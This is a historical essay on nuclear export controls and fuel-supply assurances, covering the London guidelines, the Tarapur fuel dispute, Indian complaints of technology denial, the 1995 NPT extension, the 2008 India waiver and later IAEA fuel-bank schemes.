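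No developing country took part in the meetings, although India's test had prompted them. India learned the terms only after the exporters had settled them, as did Iran, Brazil and Argentina, which were among the countries with ambitious reactor plans. The IAEA published the group's guidelines in 1978.

| Rule | Who applies it | Buyers covered | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT Article III.2 (1970) | Treaty members, as a legal duty | All states without nuclear weapons | Safeguards on the nuclear material concerned |
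| Zangger list (1974) | Committee members, voluntarily | States without nuclear weapons outside the treaty | A defined list of items, a pledge against any explosive use, and the same terms on re-export |
| London guidelines (1978) | Fifteen suppliers including France, voluntarily | All states without nuclear weapons | Also protection against theft, controls on know-how, supplier consent to sensitive re-exports, and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing |

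The last item in the table mattered most to buyers. The guidelines asked suppliers to hold back enrichment and reprocessing plants, or at least to encourage buyers to accept plants with foreign partners instead of national ones. A country that obtained enrichment technology had to agree not to enrich beyond 20% without the supplier's consent. These terms made no exception for NPT members, so a member that had opened its whole nuclear programme to inspectors faced the same restraint as India when it asked for an enrichment plant.

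Goodman reports that developing countries object that the treaty does not divide nuclear technology into "sensitive" and ordinary kinds. Suppliers reply that controls make trade easier by giving exporters confidence that nobody will misuse what they sell. Article IV left each supplier free to refuse a sale. Before 1975, however, a country that could not get a plant from one exporter could try the next, and the London group set out to end this competition among suppliers.

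Suppliers were still selling enrichment and reprocessing technology in the mid-1970s. West Germany agreed in June 1975 to provide Brazil with both, along with reactors, and France had contracted to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. *Whack-A-Mole* (Sarkar, 2018) describes the efforts of Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter to stop such exports as only partly successful. France gave up the Pakistani plant in 1978 but kept its decision quiet because it feared a backlash at home, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*. French institutions had also disagreed over how to respond to India's 1974 test. The atomic energy commission sent a telegram of congratulation, while the foreign ministry set about renegotiating France's contracts with India.

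Washington also wanted the London group, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material, not only what it imports. France and West Germany would not agree. The group did not meet between 1978 and 1991, and it did not adopt the condition until 1992. In the meantime, each supplier set its own terms, and several changed them for customers who had already signed contracts.

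### A shortage, a shareholding and an embargo

The first shock to fuel buyers came from a shortage of enrichment capacity, not from concern about weapons. In the early 1970s, the United States enriched nearly all the reactor fuel used outside the communist countries. By mid-1974, its Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the enrichment plants, had sold all the capacity it expected to have, and it stopped taking orders. It also told some foreign customers, including Brazil, that contracts they had thought firm were now conditional.

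Brazil's agreement with West Germany followed within a year. Brazilian officials had long wanted their own fuel cycle, so the American decision was probably more of an opportunity than a cause. Still, it gave them an argument that no assurance about American intentions could answer. Even a well-meaning supplier may run out of capacity, leaving a buyer with a half-built power station and no other source of fuel.

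Owning part of a plant looked like a remedy. Iran joined Eurodif after Sweden, which had co-founded the company in 1973, pulled out. Iran held 40% of a joint company with France, and that company held 25% of Eurodif, giving Iran a 10% share of the plant and its output. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion towards construction.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned most of the nuclear programme, cancelled its fuel purchases and asked for the loan back. Eurodif claimed damages for the broken contract. When Iran later revived its programme and wanted the uranium, France declined to deliver it. A 1991 settlement returned about $1.6 billion to Iran, which kept its shares but never received enriched uranium from the plant.

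Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The case supports them only in part, because Iran abandoned the contract first, so it does not show that France would have cut off a partner that kept paying. It does show that a shareholding does little to secure supply once the two governments have fallen out, because the plant was in France and its product could not leave without a French export licence.

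After India's nuclear test, Canada suspended nuclear co-operation with India and, in December 1974, announced stricter conditions for all other buyers, including those with existing contracts. It wanted a say in whether buyers reprocessed Canadian uranium, enriched it beyond 20% or passed it on. On 1 January 1977 it stopped shipments to the European Community and Japan, which had broken no contract but had not accepted the new terms. Deliveries resumed about a year later, after interim agreements.

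All these buyers except France belonged to the NPT. The embargo worked as a bargaining tactic, since the buyers accepted much of what Canada asked for. But they also learned that treaty membership and a clean record did not protect their contracts when a supplier changed its policy, even if another country's conduct had caused the change.

### Tarapur

The longest of these disputes was over India's own fuel contract. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply all the enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, for their expected thirty-year life. This promise was far more exact than anything in Article IV. In return, India accepted safeguards at Tarapur, promised to use the fuel only for peaceful purposes, and agreed not to reprocess it without American consent. It also promised to use only American fuel in the reactors, which left it dependent on a single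 supplier until 1993.

The test did not break these terms, because the plutonium had come from a different reactor. The United States asked India for a further commitment that Tarapur fuel would stay at Tarapur, and India gave it in 1974. Deliveries continued but slowed. The foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the lower house of parliament in April 1981 that India had at first received fuel on demand (Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981)). After the US government changed its licensing procedures in 1975, shipments fell behind, and the two countries had to agree on a delivery schedule in 1976.

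#### The Act of 1978

President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978. The Act made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports to any country without nuclear weapons, including exports under existing agreements. Exporters had to apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which checked each application against the Act. If the commission could not approve an export, the president could still authorise it if he judged that refusal would seriously harm non-proliferation or national security. Congress then had sixty days to overrule him.

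The Carter administration had opposed a unilateral cut-off while Congress was drafting the law. Its officials preferred to renegotiate agreements one by one, and feared that customers who had built power stations relying on American fuel would look for other suppliers or build plants of their own. But several members of Congress expected a firm rule to lead more countries to accept full inspection. The two sides compromised on a grace period. The new condition would apply to licence applications filed more than eighteen months after the Act, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would occur after twenty-four months.

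The Act also directed the president to negotiate an International Nuclear Fuel Authority, which would assure fuel supplies to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under national control. On paper, this was a complete bargain of access in return for controls. Governments never created the authority, so buyers faced the new conditions without the supply assurance meant to accompany them.

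India answered that it would accept inspection of all its plants when every other state did, including the nuclear powers. Two years of talks did not change its position. Two shipments reached India during the grace period, and the American exporter applied for licences for two more, in September 1978 and August 1979, covering about 38 tons. Both applications met the first deadline, but the US government took so long over them that the second deadline, 10 March 1980, passed before either shipment had left port. By then, operators at Tarapur were running the reactors at reduced power to save fuel.

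American officials disagreed about what US law required. James Michel, a State Department lawyer, argued that Congress had set the second date only to catch exporters who filed early to avoid the rule, and that the government's delays should not count against the buyer. The commission read the date as absolute, and on 16 May 1980 it found that it could not issue the licences. Carter overruled it a month later.

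#### The argument in Washington

Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, gave the U.S. Senate committees several reasons for sending the fuel. India had said it would honour its side of the 1963 agreement only as long as the United States did. If supplies stopped, India might reprocess the used fuel or end the inspections at Tarapur, and no country had ever withdrawn a plant from IAEA safeguards. Customers elsewhere would conclude that American contracts were unreliable. The Soviet Union, which had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier, had already offered to supply Tarapur. In his message to Congress, quoted by ThePrint, Carter put the legal risk first, saying that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement.

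Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford University, thought this amounted to giving in to blackmail. The used fuel at Tarapur contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, or over 120 of the IAEA's "significant quantities", and he called it "a kind of hostage". Further shipments would add to the plutonium until 1993, when India would consider itself free of all restrictions anyway. Senator Abraham Ribicoff pointed out that earlier American concessions had brought no progress. Glenn predicted that refusing any other country would be extremely difficult after making an exception for this one. When Frank Church, who chaired the foreign relations committee, asked whether the decision would make it easier to persuade Brazil or Argentina, Christopher conceded that it would not, but he still expected them to be persuaded.

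The American controls on the used fuel depended on continued supply, so, as Rowen's objection suggests, every delivery gave India more material with which to resist new conditions. An NPT member could not have bargained this way, because its safeguards come from the treaty and do not lapse when a fuel contract ends. The country that had tested a bomb was therefore in a stronger bargaining position with its supplier than a country that had renounced one, which was not the incentive Congress intended.

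Both chambers of Congress had to object to block the shipments. The House of Representatives voted to block them, but the Senate let them go ahead by 48 votes to 46. The administration had promised Congress that later shipments would have to meet the 1978 conditions.

#### A substitute supplier

By April 1981, only one of the two shipments had arrived. That month, American officials told an Indian delegation that they could offer no hope of further fuel and suggested an "amicable termination" of the agreement. Rao told parliament that some delays had been so long that they almost amounted to default. Samar Mukherjee, an opposition member, accused the Americans of using the delays for blackmail, a charge Rowen had made against India.

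Some members of India's parliament urged the government to declare the agreement over and reprocess the fuel. Rao said the agreement had advantages for India and wanted to keep it, but on its original terms. He argued that a 1978 act could not alter a 1963 contract. The United States replied that its officials could not ship what American law forbade. To get around this, it proposed in July 1982 that France deliver the fuel while the rest of the 1963 agreement stayed as it was.

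France raised no objection to reprocessing, but then asked for safeguards that would continue after 1993. Rao told the upper house that October that he had refused (Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982)). Members were sceptical. Jaswant Singh asked why India should trust France, which had not delivered the fuel India had sought for years for a reactor at Kalpakkam. Piloo Mody called it childish to keep demanding that a supplier honour its contract when it had plainly refused, and wanted the government to arrange fuel at home. India and France reached an agreement soon afterwards, and the first French fuel arrived in May 1983.

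The next dispute was over spare parts. In August 1983, nine U.S. senators responded to India's urgent request for reactor components by introducing *Senate Resolution 198* (1983), which noted that India had not joined the NPT. *Tarapur*, a legal brief from the Wisconsin Project, an American arms-control group, argued that India was in breach, rather than the United States as India claimed. It said the United States could suspend the fuel deliveries France was making on its behalf until India gave assurances about its obligations. The brief urged action before 1993, when the deliveries were due to end. France supplied the plant until the agreement ended that year, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993).

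India therefore received fuel for the full thirty years, although it came late and partly from another country. This is hard to see as reassuring for other buyers, even if the promise was arguably kept, because India obtained the fuel through a presidential override, a two-vote margin in the Senate and the consent of a third government, and few buyers could count on all three. India's leverage over the used fuel and its importance after the invasion of Afghanistan helped it more than the text of the contract did.

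The United States did not get what it wanted either, since India never accepted full-scope safeguards under this pressure. The administration had originally warned that customers would turn to other suppliers. This partly came true, although Washington itself found the other supplier for India. One country is weak evidence for judging the Act. Christopher testified that Spain and Argentina were moving towards full inspection, but he did not show that the threat of a cut-off was the reason.

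### Three attempts to repair trust

In April 1977, Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer the commercial reprocessing of used fuel, and he hoped other countries would do the same. Japan and several West European governments were counting on plutonium as a future fuel and did not want to follow. That October, the United States launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) in Washington to study the issues in dispute.

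The founding conference of the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE) asked participants to examine how to make nuclear energy widely available, especially to developing countries, without spreading weapons. It also declared that INFCE was "not a negotiation" and that its results would not bind anyone. Sixty-six countries took part, compared with fifteen in the London supplier talks. Egypt, Canada and India jointly chaired the group on uranium and heavy water, although Canada had ended its nuclear co-operation with India the year before. Iran, France and West Germany chaired the enrichment group. Australia, the Philippines and Switzerland led the group on long-term assurances of supply, which discussed arrangements for buyers and sellers to help one another in a shortage and, more ambitiously, an international fuel bank.

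*The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*, by Skjoldebrand, who had co-ordinated the IAEA's technical help to the study, records 134 working-group meetings and about 25,000 pages of reports. At the final conference in Vienna in February 1980, the groups presented their reports with no dissenting views, and the participants announced that they had found ways to strengthen assurances of supply while minimising the risk of proliferation.

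That unanimity was easy to reach because governments had agreed in advance that the reports would contain no policy recommendations. A supplier could endorse a chapter on reliable deliveries without having to deliver anything. The Americans had also not persuaded the others to give up plutonium fuel. Less than three months after the conference closed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to approve the fuel for Tarapur.

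In June 1980 the IAEA's Board of Governors set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply to advise on making supplies of nuclear material, equipment, technology and services more predictable over the long term, in accordance with "mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation". The difficulty was agreeing on what was mutually acceptable. Importing countries wanted suppliers to stop adding conditions to agreements already in force. Suppliers wanted to remain free to respond to events such as the Indian test, and several regarded full-scope safeguards as a condition of any assurance. France told the IAEA's general conference that year that it favoured an organised market with guaranteed supplies at a reasonable price, and that whatever it transferred should be used peacefully (IAEA).

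About fifty states attended the sessions and tried to decide everything by consensus. A progress report in the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982) describes two working groups. One collected draft principles for nuclear co-operation and tried to merge them into a single text. The other worked on emergency back-up for buyers whose supplies had failed, starting from a paper by Yugoslavia and four possible mechanisms that the IAEA's staff had drawn up. The committee also planned to discuss "revision mechanisms", or procedures for changing an agreement. This issue was central to the Canadian and American disputes, in which one party had rewritten the terms and the other had to accept them or go without.

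In April 1982 the committee saw good prospects for agreement on the principles, but after seven years its members still could not agree on how far a supplier's non-proliferation conditions could limit its duty to deliver. The committee suspended its work in 1987. Emergency back-up was the more practical half of the agenda, but it depended on resolving the same dispute. It required deciding which interruptions deserved help, and the members disagreed about buyers cut off for refusing new safeguards.

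Developing countries had meanwhile pressed for a conference under the United Nations, where they had a large majority. In December 1980 the General Assembly decided to hold one on international co-operation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the organisers planned it for Geneva in August 1983. Governments then failed to agree on an agenda. The conference was postponed to 1986, according to *Peaceful uses of nuclear energy*, a notice of the time, and later to spring 1987. Its sponsors hoped for universal principles of co-operation that would give weight to the needs of developing countries, but suppliers would not accept any that loosened their export conditions.

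The conference finally met from 23 March to 10 April 1987 (United Nations, *Draft Report of the Conference*, 1987). Delegates exchanged a good deal of technical information but did not agree on any principles, and the General Assembly majority that had convened the exporters could not make them sell.

The market had also changed since 1974. Many countries had stopped ordering new reactors, and the accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 made governments warier still. Eurodif and its European competitor Urenco had broken the American near-monopoly on enrichment, and there was now more capacity than the world's reactors needed, so most buyers could find a fuel supplier. Suppliers therefore faced less pressure to make binding commitments, and the countries that still had trouble buying, above all India, had fewer allies among the industrial states that had once shared their complaint.

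## Complaints of technology denial and the treaty's extension, 1987 to 2008

When the supply talks ended in 1987, India and other developing countries had an unresolved grievance and no negotiation in which to pursue it. The United States was also restricting sales of supercomputers and rocket technology to India, fearing they would help India build nuclear weapons and missiles. Indians came to call all these controls "technology denial".

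### The complaint and the suppliers' reply

One complaint was that exporters had written the London guidelines of 1978 without any developing country. At a 1995 conference on the future of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Indonesia asked for "multilaterally and legally binding commitments" in their place, and Iran wanted every treaty member to share in the decisions, according to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995). Treaty members in the Non-Aligned Movement, most of them developing countries, proposed a committee of treaty parties to set export criteria, agree on a list of controlled goods and ensure supply.

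Developing countries also object that suppliers punish them for presumed intentions. A supplier can refuse a sale without showing that the buyer has broken any promise, and the buyer has nowhere to appeal. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’* (Pandey, 2026) quotes the Non-Aligned states' description of such refusals as "politically motivated restrictions". Whatever the motive, a control that keeps a country from learning to make a product protects the companies that already sell it. A country that keeps all its promises may therefore remain a customer indefinitely on terms it did not help to write.

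Indian officials had called the non-proliferation system a form of "apartheid" since the late 1960s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* (1998). The best-known use of the word came after India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, when Jaswant Singh, senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). By "international nuclear apartheid" Singh meant unequal standards of security, not export controls. He argued that the nuclear powers and their allies relied on nuclear deterrence while telling India to do without it. His main complaint about suppliers was that they broke their own rules. China had passed nuclear and missile technology to Pakistan, and the United States had still been willing to certify that China was not spreading weapons.

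Singh did not ask for reactors or fuel, and offering them would not have answered his argument. Some Indians rejected that argument. A critic in Himal Southasian's *India doomsday clock* argued that India was more secure before the tests than it had been ten years earlier, and that testing contradicted India's doctrine that nuclear deterrence was abhorrent.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) answered the complaint about exports in an August 1997 paper, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Australia* (1997). The group acknowledged that non-members had taken no part in writing the guidelines, but said that its own members, most of them major importers, had to give the same assurances as anyone else when they imported nuclear goods. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea had recently joined, and most of the 34 members had accepted guidelines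 they had not helped to draft. Members had refused only 0.66% of applications for nuclear export licences between 1993 and 1996, nearly always because the buyer had nuclear plants that were closed to inspectors.

The refusal rate understates how many sales were blocked, because exporters seldom apply for a licence they know their government will refuse. From 1992 the group's rules excluded most nuclear sales to India in advance, so few of those lost sales would have appeared as refusals. The rate does suggest that treaty members could usually buy what they asked for, and some of them agreed. In 1995 Indonesia said it was satisfied with nuclear co-operation so far, and Malaysia said it had not experienced discrimination, though it still wanted a forum for complaints. Australia attributed the slow spread of nuclear technology to cost, infrastructure, finance and public opinion. None of this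 answered the objection that the group was closed. At the suppliers' seminar in 1999, a speaker asked why they did not move their procedures into the IAEA if those procedures were so open (Nuclear Suppliers Group (1999)).

### Two Cray computers

In the 1980s India tried to buy an XMP-24, a two-processor supercomputer from the American company Cray Research, for monsoon research. The US government considered it too advanced to release. In October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi was due to visit the United States, the two governments settled on the single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister told India's upper house that the smaller machine met the country's needs and used the same type of processor (Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987)).

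The conditions caused lasting resentment. The India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray* reports that the Cray computer, at a weather-forecasting centre in New Delhi, remained under direct American security until 1994. Indian engineers who wanted to use it for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles could not get access. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), in the Washington Post, reported that the Indian press called this American high-handedness, while Cray cited it as proof that the safeguards worked.

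In about 1990, Cray built a second machine, priced at $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials then argued for two years over how to keep it from being used for weapons, and India pulled out of the deal in December 1992. By then India had its own computer, the PARAM. A computing centre that the government founded in November 1987, a month after the compromise over the XMP-14, had produced it within three years on a budget of $10 million. The centre's engineers connected as many as 256 small, readily available computers instead of trying to copy Cray's very fast processors. According to Auerbach, the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, though far less powerful than the best Cray models, and cost $350,000. The centre had sold 30 PARAMs by 1996, four of them abroad.

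Cray's director of trade affairs, Lisa Kjaer, concluded that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, thought the outcome vindicated the policy. He argued that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. Kjaer was judging the policy by lost sales, while Milhollin was judging it by the computing power available to weapon designers. The restriction did not last. In 1996 another American company shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in Bangalore, according to US officials cited in The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998).

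### A rocket engine from Russia

Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which give more thrust per kilogram than other rocket fuels. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) needed one for a new rocket that would carry heavy communications satellites. It had tested a small version in 1989 but wanted to save time, so in January 1991 it ordered two engine stages from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make more. With this purchase, the Indian government expected to have the rocket in five years (Lok Sabha's *Revision of M.T.C.R* (1993)).

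The sale conflicted with the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six partners had begun in 1987 to limit exports useful for long-range missiles. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) announced a two-year ban on licensed American exports to ISRO and Glavkosmos, imports from them and government contracts with them. Washington also offered Russia access to the commercial launch market and a part in the International Space Station if it dropped the roughly $120 million contract, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). The United States was therefore offering access to Russia, the supplier, rather than to India, the country whose access it wanted to restrict. Russia announced in July 1993 that it could not transfer the technology, but it still sold India the engines, seven in all.

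The case supports the complaint about presumed intent. Liquid hydrogen boils away quickly, which makes it a poor fuel for a missile that has to stand ready. The regime's limit was based on the engine's total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time), so no one had to show that India planned to use the engine in a missile. The Russian engine exceeded the limit about fifty times over. But the limit was published, and ISRO could have checked it. The Week blames ISRO for failing to do so, and reports that one official at ISRO headquarters had predicted both the sanctions and the Russian retreat.

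A senior ISRO scientist suspected commercial motives. In a press report reproduced by Sikh Heritage Education, he said the American company General Dynamics had earlier offered India the same technology at more than twice the Russian price. The offer shows that the company wanted the business, but not that the US government would have licensed the sale.

While the contract was in doubt, ISRO's chief predicted a delay of only two years if it failed. Down To Earth's *Indian officials optimistic* reports that other administrators expected at least seven, but that some scientists welcomed the chance to revive neglected research at home. The rocket was due in 1995 or 1996 but first flew in April 2001, with a Russian engine. ISRO began developing its own cryogenic stage in 1994. The stage failed in its first flight test in April 2010 and succeeded at the start of 2014. Ghoshal's *India’s GSLV Mark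 III* describes the technology as "delayed by two decades".

Denial therefore pushed Indian computing towards a cheaper design and probably sped it up, but it seems to have delayed the rocket engine by many years. The PARAM's designers could buy their components on the open market, while ISRO had to learn to make most of a cryogenic engine itself. But parallel computing might have attracted Indian engineers without the controls, and the five-year plan for the rocket might have slipped even with Russian help.

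### Tighter rules after Iraq

In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had put much of its effort into buying dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses and were not on the suppliers' lists. It used them to build the listed equipment itself.

Twenty-seven supplier countries responded at a meeting in Warsaw in April 1992, where they adopted controls on some 65 dual-use items (Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992)). All the countries were European except Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. They also agreed to tell one another when they refused a dual-use sale, and to consult the country that had refused before approving a similar transfer. This would make it much harder for a rejected buyer to get the same goods from another member.

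The Warsaw meeting also made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear supply to countries without nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) allows exceptions for existing contracts and for items essential to the safety of existing plants. The United States had imposed this condition alone in the Tarapur dispute, and a committee of treaty members had recommended it at the 1990 review conference.

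The Warsaw rule ended the advantage that India and other outsiders had under Article III.2 of the NPT, and gave countries a material reason to join. But two years later, in 1994, the NSG made joining the treaty a less certain route to supply by adopting a "non-proliferation principle". Under it, a supplier should approve a sale only when satisfied that the sale would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer met every other condition. Iraq had shown why suppliers wanted this discretion, but the principle also extended suppliers' judgments about intent to countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons and admitted inspectors.

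### The extension of 1995

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members could extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. The decision gave countries without nuclear weapons a rare chance to demand better terms. The members met in New York in April 1995, and on 11 May the 174 states taking part made the treaty permanent without a vote. India did not attend.

They obtained a set of principles on access that diplomats called politically binding. The text, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1996), reaffirmed the right to peaceful nuclear energy "in conformity with articles I, II as well as III". The mention of Article III was new and tied the right to safeguards. The principles also called for preferential treatment of treaty members without nuclear weapons, with attention to the needs of developing countries. They sought to make export controls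 more transparent through "dialogue and cooperation" among interested members.

Iran and Indonesia had wanted a share in decisions, and transparency gave them much less. The NSG responded to the call for transparency with its 1997 paper and a seminar open to all states, but it kept the power to write the guidelines. In another of the 1995 principles, the treaty's members endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of new supply, a rule that 27 exporters had adopted three years earlier.

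The suppliers conceded little in the debates. The US delegate said that Article IV was not "an assistance or resource transfer provision", and that each country could choose which foreign programmes to support. Iran insisted until the last day on a paragraph against unilateral restrictions, but the rest of the Non-Aligned group did not support it. The conference then failed to agree on a final declaration, mainly because of disputes over disarmament, and the text already agreed on nuclear co-operation lost most of its authority.

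Other incentives probably did more to secure the extension. Arab states say they agreed because of a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, according to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts resolution on Middle East*. The nuclear powers had offered new assurances that they would not use nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none, and the United States had dropped its demand that a planned nuclear test ban let members withdraw easily after ten years. South Africa, which had dismantled its small nuclear arsenal, contributed ideas for the decisions that accompanied the extension (Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*).

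Opponents of indefinite extension also lacked the votes to stop it. Around 25 Non-Aligned states preferred a shorter or renewable term, but they had not united behind an alternative. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, told delegates that a majority for indefinite extension already existed (United Nations (1995)). *A subtle call to greatness* attributes the outcome to American power after the Cold War, which allowed Washington to entrench a regime "widely considered unjust". The absence of a vote therefore shows that governments accepted the extension, but it is weak evidence that they all thought the treaty fair.

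Making the treaty permanent also meant that members could no longer use the threat of letting it expire as leverage. Singh objected instead that the extension had legitimised five countries' nuclear arsenals for ever and left India no choice but to become an open nuclear power.

### The waiver for India

In 2005 the United States set out to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India, which had neither joined the treaty nor given up its weapons. The NSG's rules made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, and India did not meet it. On 6 September 2008 the group's 45 members agreed by consensus to exempt India from that condition.

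The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) allowed suppliers to sell India nuclear and dual-use goods for its inspected civilian plants. In return, India had agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to IAEA inspection and accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It had also agreed to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, follow the group's export guidelines and refrain from transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it.

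| Term | NPT member without nuclear weapons | India under the 2008 waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Renounces them by treaty | Keeps them |
| Safeguards | All its peaceful nuclear material | The plants it declares civilian |
| Nuclear tests | Treaty ban | Voluntary moratorium |
| Reactors and fuel | Eligible to buy | Eligible to buy for inspected civilian plants |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Suppliers exercise restraint | Suppliers exercise restraint |

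India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, welcomed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver as the end of the "technology denial regime" and of his country's nuclear isolation, and as recognition of its "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" (Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*). A practical argument for the waiver was that it brought more of India's plants under inspection and committed India to controlling its own exports, after decades of refusal had failed to bring the country into the treaty or stop it from testing.

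The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) condemned what it described as strong-arm American pressure on six governments that had opposed the deal, and said the waiver violated the NPT.

It is hard to argue that the waiver violates the treaty, because it preserves the safeguards that Article III.2 requires and Article IV does not reserve trade for members. It is harder to say whether the trade indirectly helps India's weapons programme, since imported fuel for civilian reactors could leave more Indian uranium for military ones. Article I forbids nuclear powers to assist such a programme, but it does not clearly cover such indirect help.

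The waiver broke with the political bargain of 1995. Treaty members had agreed that new supply should depend on full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and India offered neither. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* notes that many suppliers ignored this principle after the American initiative. Members still had the right to buy nuclear technology, but a country could now get much of the same trade without renouncing nuclear weapons. Members had made the treaty permanent as part of the 1995 bargain and could not reverse that.

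The suppliers made an exception for India alone, although they could have defended a general rule that let any country outside the treaty earn access by meeting published conditions. Pakistan was given no equivalent conditions to meet. The suppliers also avoided specifying what would happen if India conducted another nuclear test. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) notes that the waiver does not directly mention future tests. The waiver provides only for members to consult if circumstances require it.

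In the waiver, the group asked its chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, which gave India a limited voice in the rules. India and Pakistan later applied for full membership. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group has turned both down because they remain outside the NPT. India therefore follows guidelines that it cannot vote on.

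## Fuel guarantees and fuel banks, 2003 to 2019

While suppliers were negotiating India's exemption, the IAEA was discussing reactor fuel guarantees for countries that had joined the NPT, in the hope that they would then see no need for enrichment plants. Governments had abandoned talks on such guarantees in 1987 and resumed them after an Iranian opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. Investigators then traced centrifuges in Iran and Libya to a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Export controls had failed to keep the equipment from determined buyers, and Iran could argue that Article IV gave it a right to enrich.

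In October 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed that civilian programmes should produce weapons-usable material only in plants under multinational control. Rauf (2015), who co-ordinated the agency's work on fuel assurances from 2003 to 2012, says the aim was to assure supplies and preserve countries' options while minimising new enrichment and reprocessing plants. Like the American plan of 1946, the proposal covered countries that already had such plants as well as those that did not.

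President George W. Bush proposed in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington on 11 February 2004 that the leading exporters ensure reliable fuel at reasonable cost for states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He also called on the NSG to refuse equipment for either process to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. This was a direct exchange of access for restraint, but only countries without plants would have had to give anything up.

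ElBaradei had meanwhile appointed a group of experts under Bruno Pellaud, a Swiss former head of IAEA safeguards. Their report of February 2005 assessed each possible arrangement by how well it would prevent the spread of weapons and how well it would assure supply. It suggested five approaches:

1. stronger commercial arrangements, such as long-term contracts;
2. supply guarantees backed by the IAEA, possibly including a fuel bank;
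3. voluntary conversion of national plants to multinational ownership;
4. new plants under joint ownership;
5. a more thoroughly multinational fuel cycle if nuclear power expanded a great deal.

The experts relied on voluntary participation because the treaty did not oblige anyone to hand over a plant. In the following years, governments mostly pursued the second approach, which did not affect existing owners. A German plan for a new multinational enrichment plant reached the IAEA's Board of Governors in June 2009, but the Board approved only schemes for supplying fuel or enrichment services.

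### From promises to stocks of uranium

Rauf counts about 12 proposals in the four years after ElBaradei's. They differ mainly in the backup they would offer a buyer whose usual supplier stopped delivering.

| Scheme | What backs the guarantee | Who decides on release | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-country plan of 2006 | Suppliers' promise to stand in for one another | The suppliers, with the IAEA as go-between | Not adopted |
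| UK Nuclear Fuel Assurance | A government pledge not to interrupt enrichment contracts | The UK, using the IAEA's criteria | March 2011 |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | A national reserve | The US government | August 2011 |
| Angarsk reserve | 120 tonnes of Russian low-enriched uranium (LEU) | The IAEA, with Russia's advance consent | 2010 |
| IAEA LEU Bank | 90 tonnes owned by the IAEA | The IAEA's director general | October 2019 |

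France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed the six-country plan in June 2006. If a supplier cut off a customer for reasons unrelated to proliferation, the IAEA would help the customer find another supplier. The offer was for countries that had chosen not to pursue enrichment or reprocessing. The plan cost little to set up because it required no stock of uranium, but a customer would still have depended on the same small group of governments.

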